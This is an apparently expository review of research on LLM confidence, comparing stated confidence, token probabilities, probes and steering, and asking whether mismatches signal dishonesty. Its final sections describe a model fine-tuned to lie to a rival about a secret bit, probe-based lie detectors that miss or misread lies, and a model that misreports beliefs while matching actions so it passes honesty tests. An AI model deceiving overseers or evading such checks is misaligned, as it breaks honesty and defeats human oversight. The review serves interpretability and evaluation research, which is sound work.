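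In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a token probability of about 77%, and abstention fell by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in token probability. But in every model tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after token probability was taken into account, so a threshold on token probability alone doesn't explain the decisions.

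Kumaran recognises that a threshold could cause the gap, and compares two accounts. In Account 1, stated confidence $s$ is a signal of how likely the answer is to be right, $z_T$, plus noise. In Account 2, it also contains a component $z_D$ that reflects readiness to commit and is unrelated to correctness:

$$\text{Account 1: } s=z_T+e\qquad\qquad \text{Account 2: } s=z_T+z_D$$

In both accounts, the model commits when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Kumaran uses token probability in place of $z_T$, subtracts the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts, and examines the remainder. According to the paper, the remainder should predict nothing under Account 1 and only the decision under Account 2.

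When Kumaran subtracted from the labels what token probability predicts, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness, which fits Account 2. When Kumaran subtracted from token probability what the labels predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

However, Account 1 as written also predicts this result for the labels. If the model commits when $z_T+e$ exceeds a threshold, the noise $e$ affects the decision. For example, if two answers both have a signal of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.6, the model commits to the one with noise of +0.1 and abstains on the one with noise of −0.1. In these equations, $e$ plays the same role as $z_D$.

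The analysis rules out the simpler idea that stated confidence is token probability plus errors that affect only the rating. The rating and the decision came from separate calls, so random error in one reply doesn't fully explain what they share beyond token probability.

### A test with four measurements

The one-factor model offers a better test. If a single latent variable accounts for the correlations among stated confidence, token probability, the decision and correctness, then multiplying the correlation between any two of them by the correlation between the other two gives three products that must be equal. Noise in stated confidence keeps them equal because it weakens all of that measure's correlations by the same factor. Turning a continuous quantity into a yes/no decision has roughly the same effect, so neither noise in stated confidence nor a decision threshold can explain a large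 difference between the products.

The table applies this test to Kumaran's published SimpleQA results for the labels. The products are rough because they come from converting AUROCs into correlations, assuming that scores are normally distributed within each group.

| Product of two correlations | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence with decision × token probability with correctness | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
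| Stated confidence with correctness × token probability with decision | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Stated confidence with token probability × decision with correctness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The top product is the largest for every model, and the other two are nearly equal. We would expect this pattern from two latent variables, one behind stated confidence and the decision and the other behind token probability and correctness. The ratio of the products also gives the correlation between the two variables, which is about 0.8 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Gemma 3, 0.5 for Qwen 3 and 0.3 for Gemma 4. A single latent variable doesn't fit any of the four models, but in GPT-4o the two variables are nearly the same.

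The second variable could be the model's possibly mistaken belief about its answer, rather than readiness to commit. A good measure of mistaken beliefs would predict the model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and describes stated confidence as a "behaviour-facing" confidence signal.

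The split between token probability and the other two measures, the rating and the decision, could also be method variance. The rating and the decision both come from prompts that show the model its previous answer, while token probability comes from the original question. P(True) would help separate these explanations because it is a token probability from a prompt that shows the answer. If P(True) grouped with the decision, the split would be between judging an answer and producing one, not between the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities.

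Raising the penalty for wrong answers would test whether stated confidence reflects readiness to commit. A higher penalty should make a model less ready to commit without changing how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran's two decision prompts changed the abstention rate, but they couldn't affect the ratings because the rating calls didn't include them. If a researcher announced the penalty before the rating and stated confidence fell, that would support the view that it reflects readiness to commit. If only the decisions changed, a belief compared with a moving threshold would be enough to explain the result.

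### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in thinking mode. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, including difficult ones with free-form answers. They had their own reasoning available again when they rated the answer and when they chose whether to commit to it. The gap for labelled confidence was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median of +0.16.

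This replicates the result for stated confidence, but the comparison with token probability is weak. Token probabilities were available in only seven pairs, where their median gap was −0.03. Kumaran mostly measured them 95% of the way through the reasoning, because a model has usually settled on an answer by the end. In four of the seven pairs, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. So token probability can't be treated as the better measure of correctness here, although it was for models that answered directly.

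### Hidden states after the answer

Kumaran then used SimpleQA to train two linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state at the token just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. The other predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the three confidence scores combined. In Gemma 3, the two probes reached 0.64 and 0.95.

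The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question. Kumaran concludes that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the answer options also come after the question, so some of the increase could come from the model reading them.

In Gemma 4, the decision probe's scores fell into two groups, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. This split looks more like a decision already made than a graded belief. However, the groups were 3.06 standard deviations apart, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98 if both were normally distributed, compared with 0.94 on held-out questions. The probe may therefore have separated its training questions too sharply.

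Kumaran also used *steering*, adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs. One direction was the average difference in hidden state between answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other was the same difference for token probability. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (*orthogonal*). The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3.

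In Gemma 4, Kumaran took the stated-confidence and token-probability directions and removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering with what was left of either direction still changed how often the model abstained, so two separable signals can influence the same decision. In Gemma 3, the directions were too similar for Kumaran to separate, which fits the view that stated confidence and token probability are closely related.

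### How a model produces its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, also with Kumaran as first author, traces where the rating comes from. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might compute something like confidence as soon as it has read the answer and retrieve it later. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with the model's answer followed by a line break and then a request for a rating.

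The line break mattered most. When the researchers took the hidden state at the line break from an answer with low stated confidence and inserted it into a run with high stated confidence, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. These effects peaked around layer 26, while changes at the final token before the rating took effect only in later layers. Changes at the token right after the line break, used as a control, had no such effect.

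The researchers also blocked the model's attention between particular positions, using a short prompt for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the last token to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Blocking attention from the last token to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, and blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%. These results support the idea that the model computes confidence early and retrieves it later. Most ratings did not change, however, so the model must have other routes as well.

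Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Token probabilities therefore provide only a small part of what the model uses for its rating. The hidden state has some advantage in this comparison because it contains thousands of numbers, but testing on held-out questions limits it.

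Stated confidence and token probability come from different places in the computation, since changing the hidden state that produces the first answer token didn't affect the confidence rating. But part of this separation follows from the order of the text, because a change after the answer can't affect the probability of an answer already written. The two computations could also use the same earlier information, so different mechanisms don't by themselves show that there are two constructs.

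### Orthogonal directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue from the geometry of hidden states that the signals are separate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B three prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, one asked it only to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, and the joint prompt asked for both.

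Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for a solution. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. On test questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%. In the Qwen2.5 base model, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for an accurate rating but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

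Miao and Ungar then compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases with the average difference between correct and incorrect cases. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 with the rate-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" because they think solving the problem disrupts the rating.

The name is probably misleading. The joint prompt asks for the rating and then the solution, and the hidden states come from the prompt's last token, before the model has written either. The reversal must therefore be an effect of the prompt, not of reasoning that disrupted the rating. A negative cosine also doesn't show that the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to get wrong. Showing that would require a negative correlation between the ratings and accuracy.

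### Why orthogonal probes can agree

The cosine between two probes' weights doesn't measure how closely their outputs agree. Let the probes be $u=w_a^\top h+b_a$ and $v=w_b^\top h+b_b$, where the hidden state $h$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across questions. The constants drop out of the covariance of the outputs:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u,v)=\mathbb{E}\big[w_a^\top(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top w_b\big]=w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_b$$

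The variances are $w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_a$ and $w_b^\top\Sigma\,w_b$, so

$$\operatorname{Corr}(u,v)=\frac{w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_b}{\sqrt{w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_a}\,\sqrt{w_b^\top\Sigma\,w_b}},\qquad \cos(w_a,w_b)=\frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_b\rVert}$$

The two are equal for all weight vectors only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the hidden state varies equally in every direction.

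Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.9. One probe reads only the first number and the other reads only the second:

$$w_a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad w_b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between the probe directions $w_a$ and $w_b$ is 0, but the covariance of their outputs, $w_a^\top\Sigma\,w_b$, is 0.9. Both variances are 1, so the outputs correlate at 0.9. A single latent variable with a loading of about 0.95 on each output would produce this covariance. Two orthogonal probes can therefore be good measures of the same thing.

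Nearly parallel probes can also have uncorrelated outputs. If the two numbers are independent with variances of 1 and 100, probes with weights $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.

Low cosines are especially easy to get in large hidden states. In Qwen2.5 7B's hidden state, which has 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Suppose two probes both give a weight of 1 to the same direction, and each also has a random component of length 5 spread over directions along which the hidden state hardly varies. The cosine between the probes is about 1/26, or 0.04. If the variance is 1 along the shared direction and 0.004 along each of the others, their outputs still have a correlation of about 1/1.1, or 0.91.

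Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show that the difference matters in practice. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in several domains, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The model's hidden states have 8,192 numbers but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes, which has the same formula as the correlation above, explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another domain, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. They also found several orthogonal directions that each separated true statements from false ones across all their domains.

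A probe's weights can also differ from the direction in which the hidden states differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a probe may give weight to some hidden-state values only to cancel noise in others. When the researchers retrained their probes on different questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference between class averages.

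*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same inference as Miao and Ungar. It trains probes for six properties it counts as self-monitoring, and infers that they are structurally independent because the average cosine between their weight vectors is below 0.06. But a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the six average differences. The paper attributes this component to all six comparisons having modified the prompt. That explanation may be right, but the shared component still shows that weight vectors can look independent when the underlying differences have a lot in common.

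### What would support separate constructs

Miao and Ungar provide better evidence in an appendix, where they compare sets of directions instead of single ones. The most closely related combinations of accuracy and stated-confidence directions correlated at 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. The directions for one signal explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other. These tests account for the covariance of the hidden states, so they support a real separation, at least in models of this size. The overlap isn't zero, though, and it may be larger in bigger models.

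The most direct test would apply the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe to the same hidden states from held-out questions and correlate their outputs, separately for each task. Researchers would also need to compare that correlation with how well each probe agrees with a version of itself retrained on different questions. If two accuracy probes correlated at 0.85, but an accuracy probe and a stated-confidence probe correlated at 0.20, noise couldn't explain the difference.

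Experiments could then show whether the two signals have different causes. The intervention would have to come before both the answer and the rating, for example while the model reads the question. The results would support two constructs if one intervention changed stated confidence but not the probability of the answer, and another did the reverse. Kumaran's steering experiment doesn't meet this standard, because both directions changed the same outcome. If every intervention that affected one signal also affected the other, a single construct would remain the simpler explanation, even if the probes were orthogonal.

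## Can a single degree of belief account for what a model says and does?

The experiments that separate stated confidence from token probability concern a model's confidence in its own answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead asked nine models about facts in the world, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and put each question in many ways. In the strongest models, a single number for each case predicts most of the replies, which is the best evidence so far that internal confidence is one construct.

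### Sixteen responses and one number

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, a model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the design of a social science experiment and has to judge whether one condition produced a higher average outcome than the other.

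The models responded to 16 prompts about every case, and every prompt asked them to reason first. These are the prompts for kidney disease:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | Give the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice from five options | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
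| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs four times as much as a needless test |
| Bet | 4 | Gain four points if the patient has the disease, lose one if not |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. In each, acting has the better expected result if the probability of disease is above 20%. The other versions have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

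Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one degree of belief $z$ about each case, between 0 and 1. For a yes/no decision $j$, the belief fixes the chance of a yes:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}_j\mid z)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)\big),\qquad \text{logit}(z)=\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The constant $\beta_j$ controls how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and $\alpha_j$ controls where. With $\beta_j=2$ and a switching point of 0.2, a model says yes 75% of the time if its belief is 0.3 and 16% of the time if its belief is 0.1. The probability it states varies randomly with mean $z$, which puts the latent variable on a probability scale. Once $z$ is known, the remaining variation in the responses is independent, so $z$ has to account for whatever the responses have in common across cases, as in a one-factor model.

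To test the idea, they estimated the constants on some cases, then inferred $z$ from a model's three probability judgements about a new case and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Those models' chance of saying yes still rose with the inferred belief, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

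The equations also predicted the strongest models' decisions on kinds of prompts left out of the fitting. When Smolin and Wilder held out all the bets, or a whole domain, and predicted those decisions from the rest, the AUROC was still close to 1. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

Adding a second latent variable made almost no difference to the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. More flexible curves didn't help either. This result is evidence against some kinds of second variable, because the prompts could have revealed them. For example, if a model were more willing to bet on some patients than on others, regardless of what it believed about their health, its four bets would share variation that $z$ could not explain. A general reluctance to bet wouldn't have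 this effect, since it would only raise the switching point for every bet. Several weaker models did need a higher belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision. Each combination had only about 100 test cases, however, so the comparison could have missed a minor second variable.

### What the sixteen responses leave out

All 16 measurements are text that the model writes when prompted, so this experiment could not have detected a second variable that affects only token probabilities, probe scores or agreement among samples.

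The belief is also about the patient, not about whether the model's own answer is correct, and confidence in the answer is harder to measure. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients, and two measures of them each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.14, the measures correlate at about 0.81. If the model then answers "yes" or "no", whichever it finds more likely, its confidence in that answer is the larger of $z$ and $1-z$, which ranges only from 0.5 to 1. Converting the same two measures into confidence this way lowers their correlation to about 0.50. A model could therefore hold one coherent belief while two estimators of its confidence agreed only moderately.

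The choice of measurements probably matters more. In Kumaran's commit-or-abstain experiments, stated confidence tracked the model's later decision, while token probability tracked correctness. Smolin and Wilder measured only statements and decisions, and also found that these two go together. The studies conflict only if token probability would also have fitted a single degree of belief, which nobody has tested on these cases.

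Timing may account for some of the other disagreements. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Responses that followed the same reasoning as a decision generally predicted it better than responses that followed different reasoning about the same case. The belief therefore forms partly while the model writes, and a probe that reads the hidden state before any reasoning could disagree with a later statement because the belief has changed in between.

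Model strength is a less convincing explanation. Much of the evidence for separate signals comes from small open-weight models, and small models were also less coherent here. But Kumaran found that stated confidence and token probability also behaved differently in GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Do stated probabilities contain what actions reveal?

If a stated probability is the model's belief, it should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the stated probability is calibrated. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients and not in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 have it (45%) but only 12 of the 60 do (20%), the model's diagnoses contain information about the outcome that its stated probability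 does not.

In February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran this test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged cases of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. For each case they stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action gave some information about the true outcome that the stated probability did not.

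Knowing a model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the outcome, but mostly by small amounts. The average reduction was 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, the intervals around the average reduction included zero. The reduction also depended on the task, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

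A model with a single belief can also fail this way if it reports that belief with some random error. Its action depends on the belief and not on the error, so the action adds information to the report. Smolin and Wilder allowed for such errors by treating the stated probability as one noisy measurement among sixteen. They then checked whether decisions carried extra information about the outcome once the inferred belief was known. In highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. That figure is on a different scale from the reductions in squared error, but it is consistent with stated probabilities being slightly noisy reports of one belief.

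A second test by Yamin and colleagues requires actions to shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. They assume that how much the model values each outcome stays the same from case to case, but they don't need to know those values. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version of the rule, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

They also prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on those cases, from a nearly rational agent that believes what it states. The model still may not believe what it states, because a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs and chose its actions to match would also pass. Failing is therefore more informative than passing in an honesty evaluation, provided the evaluator can rule out ordinary noise.

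### Does token probability behave like one decision variable?

Neither of these studies included token probability. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, July 2026) examined it separately, using the difference between the *logits* of two possible answers. Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The sign of this difference shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly.

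Their test comes from neuroscience. Imagine an observer who has to say which of two patches is brighter. The observer perceives the true difference $\Delta$ with some noise $\varepsilon$, so the evidence available is

$$d=\Delta+\varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines how likely the choice is to be right. If the logit difference is a reading of $d$, four things should follow:

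1. The model chooses an answer more often as the true evidence for it grows.
2. The average logit difference moves steadily with the true evidence.
3. Among images with the same true evidence, larger logit differences go with more accurate choices.
4. As the true evidence grows, the size of the logit difference rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones.

The fourth prediction is the least obvious. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. When the true evidence is zero, $d$ is on average 0.80 away from zero whichever answer the observer gives. When the true evidence is 2, the observer errs about 2% of the time, when noise carries $d$ past zero. The noise rarely carries $d$ far past zero, so $d$ is on average only 0.37 away from zero on errors, compared with 2.06 on right answers.

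A language model gives the same logits whenever it sees the same image, so it lacks this kind of noise. Kumaran and colleagues instead made many images with the same true evidence but different irrelevant details. They tested Qwen2.5, two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash on judgements of contrast, size and shape. The third prediction held in every usable combination of model and task. The fourth failed only for Gemma 3 on contrast, where the logit difference stayed flat on errors. The most relevant result here comes from a task that involves recalled knowledge. When Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 compared the populations of two cities, the predictions about the logit difference also held, although Qwen2.5 was right only 61.8% of the time.

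The logit difference also predicted whether the model would withhold its answer. On the contrast task, the model was told to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It abstained 87.7% of the time, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were right. Its choices matched a cut-off on the logit difference in 91.6% of trials, whereas two unrelated rules with the same abstention rate would agree in about 78%. But 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also right, so the cut-off was far above 60%. The model ranked its answers well by confidence but applied the instruction poorly, much like the weaker models that treated equivalent decisions differently.

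The fourth pattern disappeared for questions about blurred pictures of several objects. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this against their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no firm prediction. That is reasonable, but it means researchers can test the theory only where they can specify the evidence in advance, which excludes most questions in an honesty evaluation.

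The study supports a single variable behind one estimator of confidence. The model's choice and its confidence both come from the same logit difference, so the fit between them does not show that independent measures agree. The experiment also did not include stated confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues think may involve a separate, later evaluation of the answer.

### Do the estimates obey the rules of probability?

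A degree of belief in the strict sense has to obey the rules of probability. For example, if only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. Matta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 1,500 hard factual questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They sampled sixteen answers per question, grouped them by meaning and added up the groups' confidences.

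The confidence scores for the groups of competing answers should sum to 1 if the groups cover all the possible answers. On average, the sum was off by 5.06 for stated confidence and by 4.13 for P(True). When the model judged the answers one at a time, it gave scores near 1 to several that contradict each other. These scores also can't be read as sample shares, because six competing answers can each receive a stated confidence of 0.95, but their shares of the samples can't average more than one sixth. Sample shares always pass the test because they sum to 1 by definition.

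Another rule concerns two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film comes from. Matta and colleagues reason that supplying the director's name makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall. Confidence measured by sampling fell on 31.0% of questions, and stated confidence fell on 4.9%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to stated scores so close to 1 that they could hardly differ.

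The 31% is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Ruiz directed the film and 90% sure that Ruiz comes from Lima. Its confidence in "Lima" is then about 81%. The researcher now tells the model that the director was Costa, about whom it knows little, and its confidence in its best answer drops to 40%. This drop is consistent with the rules of probability, because the model has learned that it was wrong about the director. Noise also produces apparent violations. If the majority answer to each question had a true probability of 0.7 and the researcher drew sixteen samples per question, the two-step question would show higher confidence about 42% of the time.

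Yamin and colleagues checked a related rule in their medical tasks. If a model estimates that 25% of patients with a given profile smoke, and that the disease affects 40% of those smokers and 10% of the nonsmokers, its overall probability of disease for such a patient should be 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 17.5%. The models' overall probabilities were usually further from the implied figure than a statistical baseline's were. Models that did well on the tests of actions did not necessarily do well on this one.

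People break these rules too, and psychologists still measure their confidence. A set of scores can rank questions by a single underlying quantity without being probabilities, just as a thermometer with uneven markings still responds to temperature. But because of the violations, we can't take a model's stated 0.95 at face value, as the belief of a coherent reasoner.

### Can we attribute degrees of belief to a language model?

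Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a *credence*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that researchers who say a model has a credence generally mean it literally. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they distinguish this from imitating a well-calibrated person. That distinction only makes sense if there is a fact about how confident the model is.

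Keeling and Street leave open the separate question of whether such credences exist. The best argument for them would be that they explain what models can do, but learned statistical patterns in language might also explain it. Keeling and Street accept that probes can predict from hidden states whether a statement is true, but a probe could do this even if the model had something more like desires than credences, as long as those desires correlated with the truth.

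They then argue that even if credences exist, the usual methods may not detect them:

- **Stated confidence.** The program picks the model's words at random from a distribution, so any single report might have been different.
- **Sampling.** The spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. Even at a temperature of 1 with no tokens dropped, which preserves the probabilities that the model learned, nobody has explained why the spread should reflect credence.
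- **Token probability.** These probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. Adding up "yes", "sure" and other synonyms helps, but it leaves out replies such as "probably". If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

The first objection proves little, since any noisy instrument could have given a different reading. Repeated reports, or a statistical model like Smolin and Wilder's, can separate the noise from the quantity being measured, and Keeling and Street accept that the distribution of many reports may be informative. Their demand for a mechanism is harder to meet. The experiments that swapped hidden states in Gemma 3 have since supplied part of one for stated confidence, by showing that the rating depends on information the model stores just after its answer. A mechanism for sampling is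 still missing.

### Belief as a good prediction or as a cause

Smolin and Wilder cite a version of *interpretationism*, a philosophical view, by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally, predicts its actions well enough. A strong model's single $z$ comes close to meeting this standard. Smolin and Wilder do not commit themselves to interpretationism, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

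The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defend a stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score, whereas most validity research looks at correlations with other attributes. Hood (2009) argues in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that no test can be valid in this sense unless some form of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that successful theories can describe real things that nobody observes directly.

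Good predictions alone don't meet the stricter standard. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of people who toss coins. If a researcher records the tosses as answers to test items, a standard model with one latent variable fits them perfectly, though the people have no coin-tossing ability. This objection doesn't apply to Smolin and Wilder, since a latent variable fitted to coin tosses couldn't predict new ones. But predictive success still wouldn't show that one internal state is responsible for what a model says and does.

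The same article rejects the idea that a latent variable is only a convenient summary of the scores. If each procedure defined its own quantity, every new set of questions would measure something new and two estimators could never measure the same thing, so confidence would be several constructs by definition. The article also argues that we can be wrong about a model's confidence only if that confidence has a true value.

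The two views can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts:

| What happens inside the model | Belief as what predicts behaviour | Belief as a real cause |
|---|---|---|
| One state drives every response, with little noise | one | one |
| Two separate computations read the same evidence and always agree | one | two |
| One state drives every response, but noise hides most of its effect | none worth attributing | one |

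The second row may describe the kidney patients. The model states a high probability for a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and decides to screen, but it might work out the probability and the decision separately from the same profile. That would not be a problem for an interpretationist, but a realist would attribute the agreement to the patient's profile rather than to a single belief.

Interpretationists and realists also treat a conflict with a probe differently. A probe's output isn't part of what the model says or does, so an interpretationist can ignore it if it doesn't help to predict behaviour. Token probabilities are harder to set aside because they govern what the model writes. In Kumaran's experiments, token probabilities and stated confidence both improved predictions of whether a model would commit to an answer, which gives an interpretationist grounds to attribute more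 than one state. A realist would first want to know whether the two scores have different causes.

Language models make that easier to investigate than people do. The 2003 article points out that most latent variable models describe differences between people, and that nobody can check whether they also hold within one person, because this would require erasing the person's memory between repetitions of a question. Researchers can start every conversation with a language model afresh, and they can also intervene on its hidden states. They could place the patient's profile at the start of the prompt, alter the hidden state there, and run all 16 requests. If one belief causes the responses, a single change in $z$ should account for the size of the shift in each.

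## When the estimators disagree, has the model been dishonest?

Suppose a probe gives a statement a 3% chance of being true, and the model asserts it anyway. It is tempting to conclude that the model lied. Research on this topic commonly defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The low score means that the hidden state contains evidence against the statement.
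2. That evidence amounts to a belief of the model's.
3. The model held the belief in the conversation where it made the statement.
4. The model was asserting the statement, not playing a part or filling in a required format.

A probe may give a statement a low score for some reason other than falsehood if it has learned to detect something that usually accompanies the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The wrong answer followed the instruction, while the right answer broke it by using round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 here but 0.000 on another of the tests. A new probe, trained partly on examples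 where the true answer breaks an instruction, scored 1.000. Better training data can therefore fix the problem, but a low score from an older probe may mean only that the answer broke an instruction in the prompt.

A probe can also miss a lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to detect either one. With the rival, its scores matched the expected answer, which was the lie. The prompt contained the bit, so the better probe may have read a stored copy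 of it rather than a belief.

A probe that detects truth well doesn't necessarily detect belief. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and the model need not represent that relation. If a calibrated probe gives 100 statements a score of 0.03, about 97 of them will be false. The probe would be equally well calibrated whether the model believed all 97 or none of them.

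### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

The main classification of these disagreements comes from Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two possible answers with the output of a linear probe trained on correctness. The models were GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, from 2019 and 2021, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The classification has three categories:

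- **Confabulation.** The output is confidently wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity.** The output and the probe each do better on different questions.
- **"Deception".** The output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.

Liu and colleagues took the last term from earlier papers and did not mean it to imply intention. They describe such a disagreement as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Jayabahu's results suggest it isn't necessary either, since a badly trained probe's estimate can match a lie.

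The datasets were BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two methods where that average improved on the probe.

| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
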